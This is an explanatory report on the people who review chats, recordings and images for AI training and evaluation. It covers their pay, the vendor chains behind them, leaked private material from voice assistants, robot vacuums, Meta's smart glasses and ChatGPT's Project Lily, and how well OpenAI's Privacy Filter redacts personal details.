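# Privacy and welfare of the people who review data for AI training and evaluation

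## Who reviews AI data and how the work reaches them

Companies that build artificial intelligence pay large numbers of people to review data. These reviewers read conversations between users and chatbots, watch recordings, outline objects in photographs, label violent or sexual material and grade what models write. Developers use the results to train models and to test them for accuracy and safety. Contractors usually recruit and manage the reviewers, often in another country, and many reviewers never learn whose product they are working on.

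Reviewers see parts of other people's private lives, and some spend their days looking at images of death and abuse. Their employers may monitor them closely, pay them little and forbid them to talk about the job. AI companies depend on reviewers' judgment to find out how their models behave, so conditions that exhaust reviewers or stop them from speaking up can affect the models.

### Why models still need people

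Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This teaches them to continue a text plausibly, but not which of two plausible answers is more useful or less dangerous. They learn that in later training, when people judge their responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, as Anthropic explains in its notice on model training. For models that handle images, people do a more basic task. They must mark the cyclists in many pictures, for example, before a self-driving car can recognise one.

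Machines now do part of this work. A computer can check whether code runs, so models can learn programming largely by trial and error. OpenAI, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, also reports a growing use of synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model. But no automatic check exists for the quality of a financial analysis or a page of advertising copy. For such work, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write long, strict checklists of what good work in their field contains, which can then be used to score a model's attempts, the journalist Josh Dzieza reports in a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, carried in Chinese by the news portal 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

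Some human work has therefore shifted from judging individual answers to setting the standard for them. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has interviewed data workers from 30 countries, expects human-checked data to be needed for as long as AI relies on machine learning (Rojas, 2025, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, AFP). His prediction is uncertain because the methods keep changing, but the hiring figures from late 2026, given below, do not yet contradict it.

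### One chat, from user to reviewer

Whether a reviewer could ever see a chatbot conversation depends first on the user's account type and settings. OpenAI may use prompts, replies, images and files from individual accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out, but it excludes business and education workspaces by default. Under Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, a consumer chat becomes available if the user has agreed to it or if a safety check flags it. At Google, this depends on a setting called Keep activity.

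The company then takes a sample. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers see "a subset of chats"; OpenAI says it sends "select portions of content" to outside providers for annotation and safety work. A user can't work out from either phrase how likely it is that a person will read a given conversation. Other chats reach reviewers because the user pressed the feedback button. Google then also collects up to 24 hours of the surrounding chats, even from people who have switched Keep activity off.

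Google and Anthropic filter chats before people review them. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before passing it to service providers. According to *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, and runs tools that filter or obscure sensitive details. Removing the link to an account does not remove a name or diagnosis that the user typed into the message, and both Google and OpenAI ask users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

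Reviewers receive each task on a screen, with the conversation, one or more replies from the model, instructions and fields to fill in. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) describes taking 20 AI training contracts on five platforms in eight months. On one of them, Fowler read prompts in which users asked whether their feelings were justified and whether they were lovable, graded the chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 and typed a justification for the grade. Fowler wondered whether these users knew they had shared such things as training data. Katya, a former journalist in Dzieza's feature, rated conversations in which people who seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam were practising their English. The criteria included how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Reviewers may also write a better reply, as Google's do.

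A second reviewer may check the work before the vendor delivers it. The AI company can then put the rating to either of two uses. In evaluation, ratings measure a model without changing it, for instance to compare a new version with the old one before release. In training, they change the model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which works in three steps:

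1. The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt.
2. Reviewers record which reply is better. Each such record is a preference label. From a large number of them the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer.
3. The chatbot writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

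The reward model scores replies that no person reads, so a reviewer's judgment affects far more than the conversations they review. This is also true of careless judgments, and reviewers who are paid by the task or work against a timer have a reason to hurry. Google also keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity from their account.

### Kinds of reviewer

Annotators attach labels to data. Much of the work is dull, such as outlining pedestrians for a car company. Depending on the batch, it can involve private data, disturbing material, both or neither. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told Rojas about whole days spent on crime scene photographs, zooming in on dead people's wounds to outline them. Annotators who label footage from Meta's smart glasses may see inside a stranger's home.

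Chat raters grade a chatbot's replies. When the prompts come from real users, raters see private data as part of their work. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's Project Lily, based on leaked documents. Raters encounter disturbing material less predictably, when a user happens to confide something terrible.

Content moderators decide whether posts on a platform break its rules, and viewing disturbing material is the core of their job. Most of the research on reviewers' health is about them. They see private data mainly when a post exposes somebody. At AI companies, the staff and contractors who read chats for signs of misuse do closely similar work. OpenAI lists investigating abuse as one of its reasons for opening a user's content, and Google has people review chats for safety even when Keep activity is off. A chat that software has flagged for violence or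 self-harm is likely to be both private and disturbing.

Other reviewers are paid to provoke bad outputs, which is called red-teaming. They write the hostile prompts themselves, so they see little of anyone's private life, but they have to dwell on disturbing subjects. Workers who have sued Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, told a US court that the job required them to converse with a chatbot about topics such as how to poison or murder someone and how to commit suicide. Scale AI told Rojas that it always warns workers of such topics in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline.

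One person may do several of these jobs, so a job title is a poor guide to what a reviewer has been exposed to. The Nairobi workers in The Standard's *Labeling the unbearable* sort images and videos of massacres, abuse and suicide, much as a moderator would, but they do it to train AI models. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyan workers doing AI training, moderation and sex chatbot work.

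### The contracting chain

AI companies reach reviewers through at least one vendor, an outside firm that recruits and manages the workforce. Silva mapped these firms for the Dutch research organisation SOMO in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Amazon apparently uses 18, and Google and Microsoft use 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour happens elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, so Silva had to work from public sources, and the true number of vendors is probably higher.

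Vendors come in two main types. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, Appen and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract people to deliver a service to a client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI offer tasks to a large pool of remote workers. They treat these workers as independent contractors and often pay them only if the client accepts the work.

There can be more companies between the AI developer and the reviewer. Scale AI has reached workers through two subsidiaries, Outlier for specialists and Remotasks for simpler tasks. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that some Kenyans on Remotasks did not know Scale AI owned it. The projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Better-paid workers can know just as little about who they are working for. An advertisement from a firm called Crossing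 Hurdles led Katya to Mercor, whose managers spoke only of "the client". Many reviewers also sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to speak about the work. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan annotator in Colombia, told Rojas that a former employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, and an NDA prevented her from naming the company.

Users' data passes down the same chain. Data protection law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A controller decides why and how to use such data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The same company can be a controller in one case and a processor in another. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is the controller for the personal data of Europeans in its model training, and Anthropic allows its service providers to handle that data only on its instructions. When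 an employer gives its staff Claude accounts, the employer is the controller and Anthropic is the processor, according to Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*. A vendor whose raters read chats for an AI company would normally be a processor.

The client has most of the power because the vendor depends on its money. By Silva's figures, a single technology company sometimes accounts for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while the client spreads its own work over many vendors. In 2023, US workers for the vendor Appen on a Google project won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. In 2024 Google, which supplied about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, ended the contract. Google cited efficiency, and no public evidence proves that the pay rise was the cause. Appen cut at least 100 employees, and the number of contractors who lost work is unknown.

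Reviewers can also lose work when a data company's ownership changes or a client leaves. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, and Google, reportedly the source of a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, quickly said it would stop working with the company. A month later Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. In Kenya, more than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026).

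### Numbers, places and pay

Nobody has a reliable count of these workers, though Rojas writes of millions worldwide. Forecasts for the industry differ widely. One consultancy valued the data-labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and expected it to exceed $17 billion within five years, while another firm, which Silva cites, expects it to reach $10.2 billion by 2034.

Expert work has grown most visibly. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers, reports that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists earning $150 an hour or more on such platforms, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

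Those rates are at the top of the range. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Only 18 per cent were open to applicants worldwide. Rates for the same kind of work also vary widely between platforms. For US residents in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The job board earns referral fees from this hiring. An advertised hourly rate also doesn't guarantee a steady income, as Katya found when her first project stopped without warning after two days.

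Ordinary reviewing in the United States pays much less. Privacy International gives a range of $10 to $25 an hour, and Anthropic told Rojas that it requires at least $16 an hour for its data labellers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers, records complaints of low wages, unpaid training and time lost waiting for tasks. In September 2025 GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about pay and conditions.

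WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association surveyed 57 workers in Kenya in 2026. In the previous month, women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) from their main platform or employer, and men about 26,100 (roughly $200). Adjusted for hours, most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living and working costs. Some men reported 229 paid hours in the month. The sample was small, the respondents volunteered, and the survey took place during the layoffs at Sama, so the figures are only a rough indication of pay across the country. Other reports give even lower figures. The Standard describes Nairobi workers who earn HK$12 (about $1.50) an hour, and The Decoder, citing Rest of World, reports pay of $5.42 for shifts of up to 12 hours labelling video for Chinese AI companies.

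Fuentes, in Medellín, works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. In the Philippines, people labelling data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI told the news site Equal Times in 2025 that they were paid less than the legal minimum and had no health insurance or paid leave. Scale AI says its safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Differences in skill do not fully explain the gap between countries. Silva cites a survey by Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin. It found that crowdworkers in poorer countries faced substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and did them at least as well.

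## Private chats and recordings that reviewers have seen

Since 2019, journalists have found that reviewers listened to bedroom conversations, read intimate messages to chatbots and watched strangers undress. How badly this exposes someone depends on what the reviewer saw or heard, whether anyone could identify the person, and whether that person expected a human to review the material.

The answers can conflict. A reviewer who reads a named customer's request for a pasta recipe learns almost nothing about the customer, while one who watches an unnamed woman undress has intruded on her privacy, even if nobody could discover her name. Someone who is paid to test a camera at home has accepted a greater loss of privacy than a visitor who walks past it.

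Identification is also a matter of degree. After a company removes the username from a chat, someone with additional information, which may be in the company's own records, may still be able to trace the chat to its writer. Data protection lawyers call data that can still be traced in this way pseudonymised.

Companies have mostly replied to these reports by saying that reviewers do not receive account names, or that software hides identifying details. The reviewers, however, were often worried about having seen things that nobody meant to show them.

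### Voice assistants

Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant wait for a spoken phrase, then record and process what follows. To improve the software, people listened to a sample of the recordings, transcribed them and checked whether the assistant had interpreted them correctly. In 2019 three news organisations reported how much these listeners could hear.

Bloomberg reported in April that thousands of Amazon employees and contractors did this work for Alexa, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Two workers in Bucharest described nine-hour shifts in which one person might review 1,000 clips. Most of the work was mundane, but reviewers also heard people at home who did not know anyone was listening. Reviewers used an internal chat room to share clips they could not make out or found amusing. Two workers believed they had overheard a sexual assault. Employees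 in Romania said they had asked for guidance on such cases and were told it was not Amazon's job to interfere.

Amazon said that its reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify the customer. Bloomberg had seen a screenshot of the reviewers' software, which showed an account number, the customer's first name and the device's serial number. The statement is consistent with the screenshot if "identify" means giving a full name and address. A reviewer could not have looked the customer up from those details alone, but Amazon could have done so quickly, and a surname spoken in the clip might have let anyone who heard it identify the customer.

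The Guardian's July report on Siri relied on a contractor who did the same job for Apple and described hearing conversations between doctors and patients, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. Many of these recordings were made by accident, when another sound triggered Siri in place of its wake phrase. The contractor said this happened especially often on the Apple Watch. Apple replied that it did not link the recordings to a user's Apple ID, but the contractor said they came with data on location, contacts and apps, which Apple collected to judge whether Siri had handled the request successfully.

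Accidental recordings are a particularly clear breach of what people expect, because someone whose watch switches itself on during a medical appointment has not addressed the device. Someone who asks Siri for the weather at least knows that a device is listening, even if they do not imagine that a person might hear the recording.

The strongest evidence from that year concerns Google, because the reporters heard the recordings themselves. VRT NWS, the news service of Belgium's Flemish public broadcaster, listened to more than 1,000 clips supplied by a contractor. In 153 of them, or up to 15 per cent, nobody had clearly given the command that should start a recording. The clips were a leaked selection, so the rate across all of Google's recordings could have been quite different. Google had removed account names, but the reporters used addresses and other details in the conversations to find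 some of the speakers, and played them the recordings. Google said that one of its language reviewers had violated its data security policies by leaking the clips.

Smith (2025) recalls in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that Microsoft's contractors often heard children's voices because Xbox consoles had started listening by accident. Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats but didn't tell the contractors where the audio came from. Facebook said the users had opted in to transcription and that it had paused the practice.

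After the Guardian's report, Apple limited human review of Siri recordings to users who had opted in. Google now lets Gemini users opt out, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*. A user who never opens the settings is excluded from human review under Apple's system but included under an opt-out system.

### Images from robot vacuums

The voice recordings reached the press through workers who wanted to expose the practice. In another case, workers circulated private images among themselves.

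In December 2022 MIT Technology Review published an investigation based on 15 screenshots of pictures that robot vacuum cleaners had taken. Gig workers in Venezuela had posted them two years earlier in closed online groups where they talked about their jobs. One showed a woman sitting on a toilet with her shorts pulled down, and another showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to Scale AI, whose contractors outlined and named the objects in them so that future vacuums could recognise furniture, cables and pets.

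iRobot confirmed that its machines had taken the pictures in 2020. It said that they were special development models, with hardware and software that its consumer products had never contained. The people who had them at home were employees and paid testers. They had signed agreements to send video to the company for training, and each robot carried a bright green sticker announcing that it was recording. The company had left it to testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way. It also said that it was ending its relationship with the service provider responsible for the leak.

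iRobot therefore had a stronger claim to consent than most of the companies in this section, and its case offers no evidence that reviewers saw inside ordinary customers' homes. But the testers' consent to recording did not cover everything that happened. In a follow-up the next month, testers told the magazine that they felt misled, and some had not understood that people outside the company would look at the images. The boy could not have given meaningful consent himself, and no tester had agreed to have images posted in a discussion group.

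Faces were visible in some of the pictures, so anyone who knew the household could have recognized the people in them. The posts also show why it is risky to rely on reviewers not knowing whom they are looking at. A worker who doesn't recognize the woman can still pass her picture to hundreds of others, one of whom might.

### Conversations with Meta AI

Chatbot users choose what to write, so accidental capture is much less of a problem with text. But people confide in chatbots, and can tell them far more than they would say to a smart speaker.

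In August 2025, Business Insider interviewed four contractors who had reviewed conversations with Meta AI, an assistant on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta had hired them through Scale AI's Outlier and a similar platform, Alignerr. According to Smith, they read chats containing users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users talked to the assistant as if to a friend or romantic partner, and sent it selfies and explicit photos.

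A single chat of that kind can expose its writer because it combines sexual content with the writer's name or phone number. The writer almost certainly believed that only software would read it. In the voice-assistant cases, an outsider usually had to do some investigating to find the speaker, whereas here the user has included contact details in the text.

One of the four contractors estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the chats they reviewed contained personal details. This is weak evidence about Meta AI users in general, because it is one person's recollection of the batches that one platform assigned, and Meta might have selected those chats for a project in which personal details were especially likely. "Personal details" could also mean anything from a first name to a home address. The contractors also said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar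 work for other Silicon Valley clients. This comparison is more useful because a reviewer who has worked for several companies applies roughly the same idea of "personal" to all of them, though four people can have seen only a small part of any company's projects.

Meta told Smith that it has strict policies on access to personal data, intentionally limits what contractors see, and instructs them how to handle any personal information they come across. But it also said that contractors on AI personalisation projects may access certain personal information as part of their work, and that its privacy policies and AI terms allow this.

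Personalisation means fitting replies to what the assistant knows about the user. A reviewer can hardly judge whether a restaurant suggestion suits someone without knowing roughly where that person lives and what they like to eat. When reviewers rate personalisation, a company therefore cannot remove all personal information without making the ratings worthless. This conflict will arise more often as assistants remember more about their users.

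### Meta's smart glasses

Meta also sells glasses with a built-in camera under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Reporters from the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten investigated what happens to the images and interviewed more than 30 employees of Sama, which did annotation for Meta in Nairobi. The newspapers published the investigation on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*.

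Most of what the glasses film never goes to Sama. Ordinary photos and videos sync to the owner's phone, and UploadVR reports that neither Meta nor its subcontractors view or train models on them. The material for review comes from the glasses' AI assistant. For example, when a wearer says "Hey Meta, translate this menu", the camera takes a picture and the assistant answers. Meta sends some of these exchanges to contractors, who rate whether the answers were useful and accurate. The Decoder reports that Sama's staff also described and categorised objects in images and videos.

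The assistant can take a picture by mistake, and a change in late 2024 made this much more likely. When the feature began to roll out earlier that year, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the question, so the glasses would have taken an accidental picture only if they mistook something else for that whole phrase. Meta then let the assistant determine from the question whether it needed a picture. Since then, an accidental picture has required only that the glasses mistake some other sound for "Hey Meta" and interpret the next words as a question about the surroundings.

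Several of the Sama workers described videos, which are harder to explain by a misheard phrase than a stray photograph is. The videos may have come from Live AI, a feature available in the United States and Canada that keeps a conversation going and can capture video clips. A wearer could start it by accident or forget to end it. These explanations are inferred from how the product works. A reviewer in Nairobi probably can't tell from a clip why the camera came on.

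The workers told the Swedish reporters about people walking out of bathrooms naked, changing their clothes, using the toilet and having sex. They said some wearers had been watching pornography and others had held up bank cards or sensitive documents. One worker described a video in which a man put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room, and his wife then came in and changed her clothes. Another said, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies" (repeated in Fortune, 2026).

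One worker thought the people in these clips did not expect a human viewer: "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." The worker was guessing about strangers, but the guess is sensible where the clip shows somebody on the toilet. The husband in the bedroom clip bought the glasses and could in principle have read Meta's terms and changed the settings, but his wife had not agreed to anything and may not have noticed that the glasses were there. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users who were already suing Meta amended their lawsuit in September 2026 to add a class of bystanders.

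It is less clear how much control the wearers had. After the Swedish investigation, UploadVR wrote that Meta AI users could not opt out of review, and The Decoder wrote that they could not turn off the processing. But Fortune attributed the footage to users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. By September, Meta's help page listed a setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences". According to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026), this setting determines whether Meta stores the images, lets people review them and trains its models on them. The September page does not show what control wearers had in February, when the workers described clips they had already seen.

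Meta replied that a light on the front of the glasses always comes on when the camera is capturing, and that the company filters visual data before review, including by blurring faces and number plates. People nearby who see the light and know what it means can tell that the camera is on, but not that a contractor in Kenya might see the recording. The workers said that the filter sometimes failed and that other intimate details remained in the images. Even if the blurring had always worked, reviewers would still have seen the person naked, just without knowing who it was.

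The evidence about the footage is workers' testimony. Sama forbade its staff to bring recording devices into the building, which was a reasonable way to protect the people in the clips but made it very hard for workers to show journalists what was on the screen. Still, several workers gave similar accounts, and Meta assumed in its reply that contractors review such images. *The Guardian* published its own investigation into the glasses on 6 August 2026 and also found that images sent to Meta AI can reach human contractors, according to Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026). By then Sama's staff no longer did the work, because Meta had ended the contract less than two months after the Swedish report, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

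### ChatGPT and Project Lily

Journalists have better evidence about ChatGPT because they have seen reviewers' instructions and some of the conversations reviewers read. In September 2026 Cox reported on Project Lily, in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The leaked material included instruction manuals, Slack messages and conversation transcripts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

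OpenAI calls these workers prompt reviewers. They read the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. They check whether ChatGPT answered what the user asked and whether its style meets a list of criteria, then rate the reply and write a critique. The criteria penalise condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement with the user). ChatGPT must also not pretend to be human. It may say that it found some information, but not that it likes something "as a chef" or knows from experience how the user feels.

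Project Lily exists to improve the tone of ordinary replies. Its reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts, and they work separately from the teams that look for threats of violence or self-harm. They can therefore see the chats of users who have done nothing to attract attention, which people might find harder to accept than a company having somebody read a user's threat to kill a neighbour.

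The reviewers see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, but not usernames. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Tech Times UK reports that it can also include hobbies and background details.

ChatGPT uses what it remembers about a user to shape its replies, so reviewers probably need the summary to judge whether a reply was suitable, much like the contractors on Meta's personalisation projects. But the summary includes facts from conversations that are not under review. Suppose a user mentions a small town in one chat, an unusual job in another and a rare illness in a third. No single chat would identify the user, but a reviewer who sees the illness in the prompt, with the town and the job in the summary above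 it, might be able to identify them using only a search engine.

OpenAI replied that it uses a model called Privacy Filter to try to remove personal information before prompts reach reviewers. It acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, especially in shorter conversations. This admission is stronger evidence than a worker's estimate would be, since the company had reason to play the problem down. The prompts that Cox saw establish that reviewers sometimes receive sensitive personal information, but neither the admission nor a leaked selection of prompts can show how often.

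Before publishing its article, 404 Media, the outlet that Cox writes for, asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the article had come out. OpenAI's policies do mention access by service providers, so users could find this information if they looked for it. But a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Users' own behaviour is better evidence of what they expect, because people routinely ask ChatGPT to keep a secret. Some may be joking, and others may only want the chatbot not to bring the subject up again, but it is an odd request to make if you believe that OpenAI's staff are reading.

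These reviewers reportedly earned more than $50 an hour, which is not low for the industry, for work that one of them called "very rote". Constantin refers to a contractor in North America. The reviewers' pay and location did not make the chats any less private. The ChatGPT case suggests that the same privacy problem arises wherever reviewers work, although people discussing the Sama case sometimes attribute it to sending data to Kenya.

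Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting. Google displays a notice in Gemini that humans review some saved chats. Users are more likely to see a notice inside the product than a help page, and a setting they must switch on is a better sign of agreement than either. These differences affect what users expect but not how much a chat reveals about them.

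### How many conversations people review

Apple and Google have said that reviewers hear only a small share of users' recordings. In 2019 Apple told The Guardian that its reviewers heard less than 1 per cent of daily Siri activations, and Google put its own figure at about 0.2 per cent of audio clips. Even a small share can amount to many recordings. If a service handled 100 million recordings a day, 0.2 per cent would be 200,000.

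OpenAI has not given a comparable figure for ChatGPT. Two users suing the company in a proposed class action allege that outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has tested that number, but it is plausible. If 500 reviewers each read 50 conversations a day for 250 working days, they would read about 6 million in a year. The 500 and the 50 are assumptions, chosen to fit the "hundreds" of contractors and a job that involves writing critiques.

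ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if each of those 6 million conversations came from a different person, the project's reviewers would have seen chats from fewer than 1 per cent of users in a year. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day is more likely to be among them than someone who uses it once a month, because they give OpenAI many more conversations to sample. They are also likely to have a fuller memory summary for the reviewer to see.

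## What redaction removes and what it leaves

The safeguards that companies cite, such as removing usernames or masking identifying details, vary greatly in strength. This invented message to a chatbot names nobody but could still identify its writer: "I'm the piano tuner in Eastmere, and last month I found out that I have Huntington's disease. How do I tell my customers?"

Removing the username leaves this message untouched, and neighbours in Eastmere would know who wrote it.

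Redaction software looks for certain kinds of detail, such as names and addresses, and masks them. If a text describes an unnamed piano tuner in a particular town who has Huntington's disease, the software would mask the town at most. The reviewer would then read about a piano tuner somewhere who has the disease, which could describe several people.

A company can also pseudonymise the chat by replacing the account with a code, such as "user 4471". The reviewer may still see the full message, and the code can make the writer easier to identify if it links several of their chats. European law generally still treats such data as personal when the company holding it can match the code to the account.

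To anonymise the chat, the company would have to change it so much that nobody could reasonably work out who wrote it, even using other sources. The result might read, "A self-employed person asks how to tell customers about a serious illness." This protects the piano tuner well, but a reviewer could no longer judge whether the chatbot gave good advice about Huntington's.

The rarer a detail is, the more it narrows the search for a person. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymisation tools, gives the example that living in Rhode Island identifies a person more than living in California does. A combination of details can be rarer still. Many people live in Eastmere and many people tune pianos, but perhaps only one person does both.

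### How Privacy Filter marks and masks text

OpenAI (2026) first documented Privacy Filter, the model it uses on Project Lily's prompts, on 22 April and released a version that anyone can download and test. A later description by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, explains how it works:

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
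2. The model scores 33 possible labels for each token, using the text on both sides of it. One label means "not private". The other 32 combine eight kinds of private detail with four positions, because a token can begin a detail, continue it, end it or be the whole of it.
3. A decoding procedure picks the best sequence of labels for the text as a whole. It rules out impossible sequences, such as the end of a name that never began, so the filter is less likely to mask only half a name.
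4. The surrounding software replaces each marked stretch with a placeholder. "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." becomes "PRIVATE_PERSON lives at PRIVATE_ADDRESS".

The eight kinds are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None covers a person's job, illness, religion or sexuality. Privacy Filter might mask "Eastmere", since OpenAI counted city names as addresses in one of its tests. But even if it made no mistakes, the reviewer would still see the piano tuner's job and diagnosis.

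### How much the filter catches

A filter's recall is the share of a text's identifying details that it finds. Its precision is the share of what it masks that is identifying. A filter with low recall exposes users, while one with low precision masks harmless words.

De Bourcy and colleagues measured recall of 98.0 per cent and precision of 94.0 per cent on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of artificial texts in six European languages. Recall fell to 79.5 per cent and precision to 41.4 per cent on SPY, a set of artificial medical consultations and legal questions, which are closer to what people confide in a chatbot. The second precision figure understates the model's performance, because SPY's labels cover only the person asking, so masking a relative's name counts as a mistake. After further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples, the model scored about 96 per cent on both measures.

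OpenAI uses its own fine-tuned version internally. The published figures are for the public version, so they are only a rough guide to what gets through to Project Lily's reviewers.

The public version depends heavily on whether the text announces a detail, as in "This is my home landline number". De Bourcy and colleagues tested this on about 1,200 short English examples per condition, with these results for recall:

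| Kind of detail | Announced before | Announced after | Not announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Password or key | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

The filter missed more than half of addresses even when users said they were giving one, which they don't always do in a chat. It also performed poorly when a user introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later. According to the model card, the filter may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, so people whose names were rare in the training data get less protection.

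An outside test was less favourable. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the public version on 32 datasets in 14 languages. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. These scores probably understate the protection, because Uppala gave credit only when the filter marked exactly the right characters. Masking a name and the comma after it would count as an error, even though a reviewer would learn nothing from it.

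Uppala also found that F1 fell almost to zero for names in Ukrainian and Persian. That test used news and encyclopaedic text, which mentions many public figures, and OpenAI designed the filter to ignore public figures. OpenAI's own tests used artificial text, and recall was 89 per cent for Russian and 86 per cent for Arabic. Neither result shows how well the filter handles real chats in Cyrillic or Arabic script.

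Some standard tests of redaction filters are unreliable. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel a newer dataset from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, the model rejected most of the original labels, usually because nothing in the text supported them. One sentence, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", was labeled as containing a passport number. A filter can do well on such a test by masking any odd string of characters, but in real chats it would blank out order numbers and bits of code. Hsu and Berlin therefore adjusted the filters they compared by counting false alarms in 100,000 real chatbot conversations.

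### From missed details to exposed chats

Recall is the share of identifiers that a filter catches, but a user cares whether any remain in their chat. Suppose that 600 chats contain three identifiers each, and that a filter has a 95 per cent chance of catching each identifier, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one of the three in a given chat is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, so about 86 of the 600 chats would still show at least one identifier.

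Real errors are not independent. A filter that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it every time it appears in the chat. An unfamiliar language or a badly formatted document makes every detail in the chat harder for the filter to find. In the example, the filter misses 90 of 1,800 identifiers. If those misses always came three to a chat, fewer people would be exposed, but more seriously, because only 30 chats would show any identifiers and those would show all of them.

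A single average also hides the differences between kinds of detail. A chat might contain a name, a phone number and an address, each announced beforehand. If the recall rates in the table were independent probabilities, Privacy Filter would catch all three only 38 per cent of the time, mostly because it misses so many addresses.

As a further safeguard, Project Lily instructs reviewers to escalate tasks that contain personal information, according to Cox. This may stop a name that redaction missed from reaching more people, but the reviewer has already read it.

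### Blurring faces in video

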